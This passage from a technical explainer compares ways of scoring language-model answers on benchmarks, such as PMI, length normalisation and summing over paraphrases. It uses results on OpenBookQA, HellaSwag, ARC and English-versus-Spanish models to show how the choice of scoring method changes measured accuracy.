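Dividing by an answer's generic probability, as PMI does, ranks the options by how probable each one makes the question, by Bayes' rule. This led Wiegreffe and colleagues to their main objection, that questions with the same answer compete with one another. An answer that fits many questions spreads its probability over all of them and gets a lower score on each.

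For example, suppose a test asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 and "Ouagadougou" 0.0005. After a generic lead-in for questions about cities, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.00001, respectively. The ratios are 40 and 50, so PMI scoring selects Ouagadougou. The numbers are again invented, but they show how a model that strongly favors the right answer can be marked wrong because that answer is also fairly likely after the generic lead-in.

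The two ways of scoring are equivalent only if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, and they need not, because the model computes them from different prompts. Kumar and colleagues tried both with GPT-J. On SST-2, dividing the label sentence's probability by its generic probability gave 75.7, while scoring the review after the label sentence gave 87.1. The second method was better on 15 of the 17 datasets. It scores the same string, the review, for every label, so the length and rarity of the label sentence don't matter. When they also summed the review's probability over several paraphrases of each label, the score rose on 16 of the 17 datasets.

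### What PMI does to accuracy

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on 16 test sets with eight models and no solved examples. PMI was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. The table shows six of the sets for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The second column is the accuracy from choosing the option with the highest probability given only the lead-in, not the question.

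| Test | Guessing | Lead-in only | Plain | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

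The gain of nearly 25 points on OpenBookQA is the strongest result for the method, and the HellaSwag result is the strongest against it. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the HellaSwag result to how the dataset was built. An older model wrote the wrong endings, which are on topic but odd in themselves, so how natural an ending sounds helps identify the right one, and PMI divides that information out. They think ARC-Easy favours stock phrases for a similar reason.

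The second column suggests that this also explains much of the gains. On OpenBookQA, the lead-in alone does far worse than guessing, so the right answers are usually rarer strings than the wrong ones. Plain scoring is therefore biased against the right answers there, and dividing by the generic probability removes that bias. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the right answers are the more common strings, so the division removes an advantage. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, since PMI gains 4 points even though the lead-in alone does slightly better than guessing. On the other sets, a gain from PMI may come from correcting for rarity rather than competition.

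The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the scoring method. Over 15 prompts for SST-2, PMI had the highest average accuracy for every model, by 2 to 12.5 points, but the standard deviation across prompts was between 7.6 and 16.1 points. OpenAI's GPT-3 researchers had earlier tried a similar method, dividing an answer's probability by its probability after only "Answer:" or "A:". According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, this improved results on only 5 of 17 datasets.

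Wiegreffe and colleagues tested PMI on their six models and three question sets, and it always raised accuracy when the prompt hid the options. For the strongest models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy was lowest when the prompt hid the options, and when the prompt showed them, PMI usually lowered accuracy, often by a lot. The best accuracy under any prompt was only slightly higher with PMI than without it, except on OpenBookQA. The researchers recommend hiding the options and using a correction like PMI for base models, and showing lettered options with no correction for instruction-trained models. These results are what we would expect if PMI mainly repairs the damage from hidden options.

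Tests of small base models still often leave the answer options out of the prompt, and the scoring methods still give different results on those tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* compared the methods on ARC-Easy using its 1-billion-parameter English and Spanish models. If the test measured only knowledge, the two models should score about the same.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Gap in points |
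|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log probability | 71.6% | 66.3% | 5.3 |
| Divided by characters | 66.6% | 60.7% | 5.9 |
| Divided by tokens | 65.7% | 57.7% | 8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2% | 56.9% | 4.4 |
| Generated answer, exact match | 33.1% | 33.2% | −0.1 |

PMI narrowed the gap slightly and lowered the English model's score by 10 points. Dividing by length widened the gap. The two models scored equally only under the strictest method, but both got just a third of the points, so that method may be too hard to reveal a difference between them.

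Testers pick a correction for each dataset. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by characters on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU, PIQA and SIQA, and uses PMI on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. These choices match the GPT-3 results in the table above on every shared dataset except ARC-Easy, where plain scoring did best. Choosing a correction for each dataset is sensible for getting the best scores from a model, but the same probabilities can then count as right on one dataset and wrong on another.

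### When there are no options to rank

Most of these corrections are meant to rank listed options better. Only some of them apply to open word prediction, because that task has one label and no other options to rank it against.

Contextual calibration doesn't work for a single label, because it needs a fixed set of labels. Dividing the log-probability by the label's length does work for a single label, and it makes sense for tracking a model on long answers, but it doesn't correct for the probability that goes to synonyms. The resulting score is also no longer the probability that the model produces the label.

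PMI can be calculated for a single label, and it is meaningful to say that the prompt makes a word six times as probable. But this ratio is no better than the word's probability as a measure of whether the model knows the answer. Its maximum depends on the word, at 1/0.04 = 25 for "sick" and 1/0.10 = 10 for "tired", so levels are as hard to compare across items as before. PMI also can't choose the answer from the whole vocabulary, because very rare words get the highest ratios. If "sleepless" went from 0.0001 after the lead-in to 0.001 after the full prompt, its ratio would be 10, higher than the 6 for "sick". Wiegreffe and colleagues add that the ratios aren't probabilities and can exceed 1. Turning them into probabilities would require a sum over all possible strings, most of them so rare that the model's estimates are unreliable.

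Summing the probabilities of variants and grouping samples by meaning still work because both estimate the probability of the right meaning and need no other options. The sum is steady, like label probability, and the samples supply the variants to add up. Accepting more variants when scoring generated text is a weaker form of the same remedy because it fixes case B but not case A. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, this closed the gap between the English and Spanish models on Natural Questions and narrowed it on TriviaQA.
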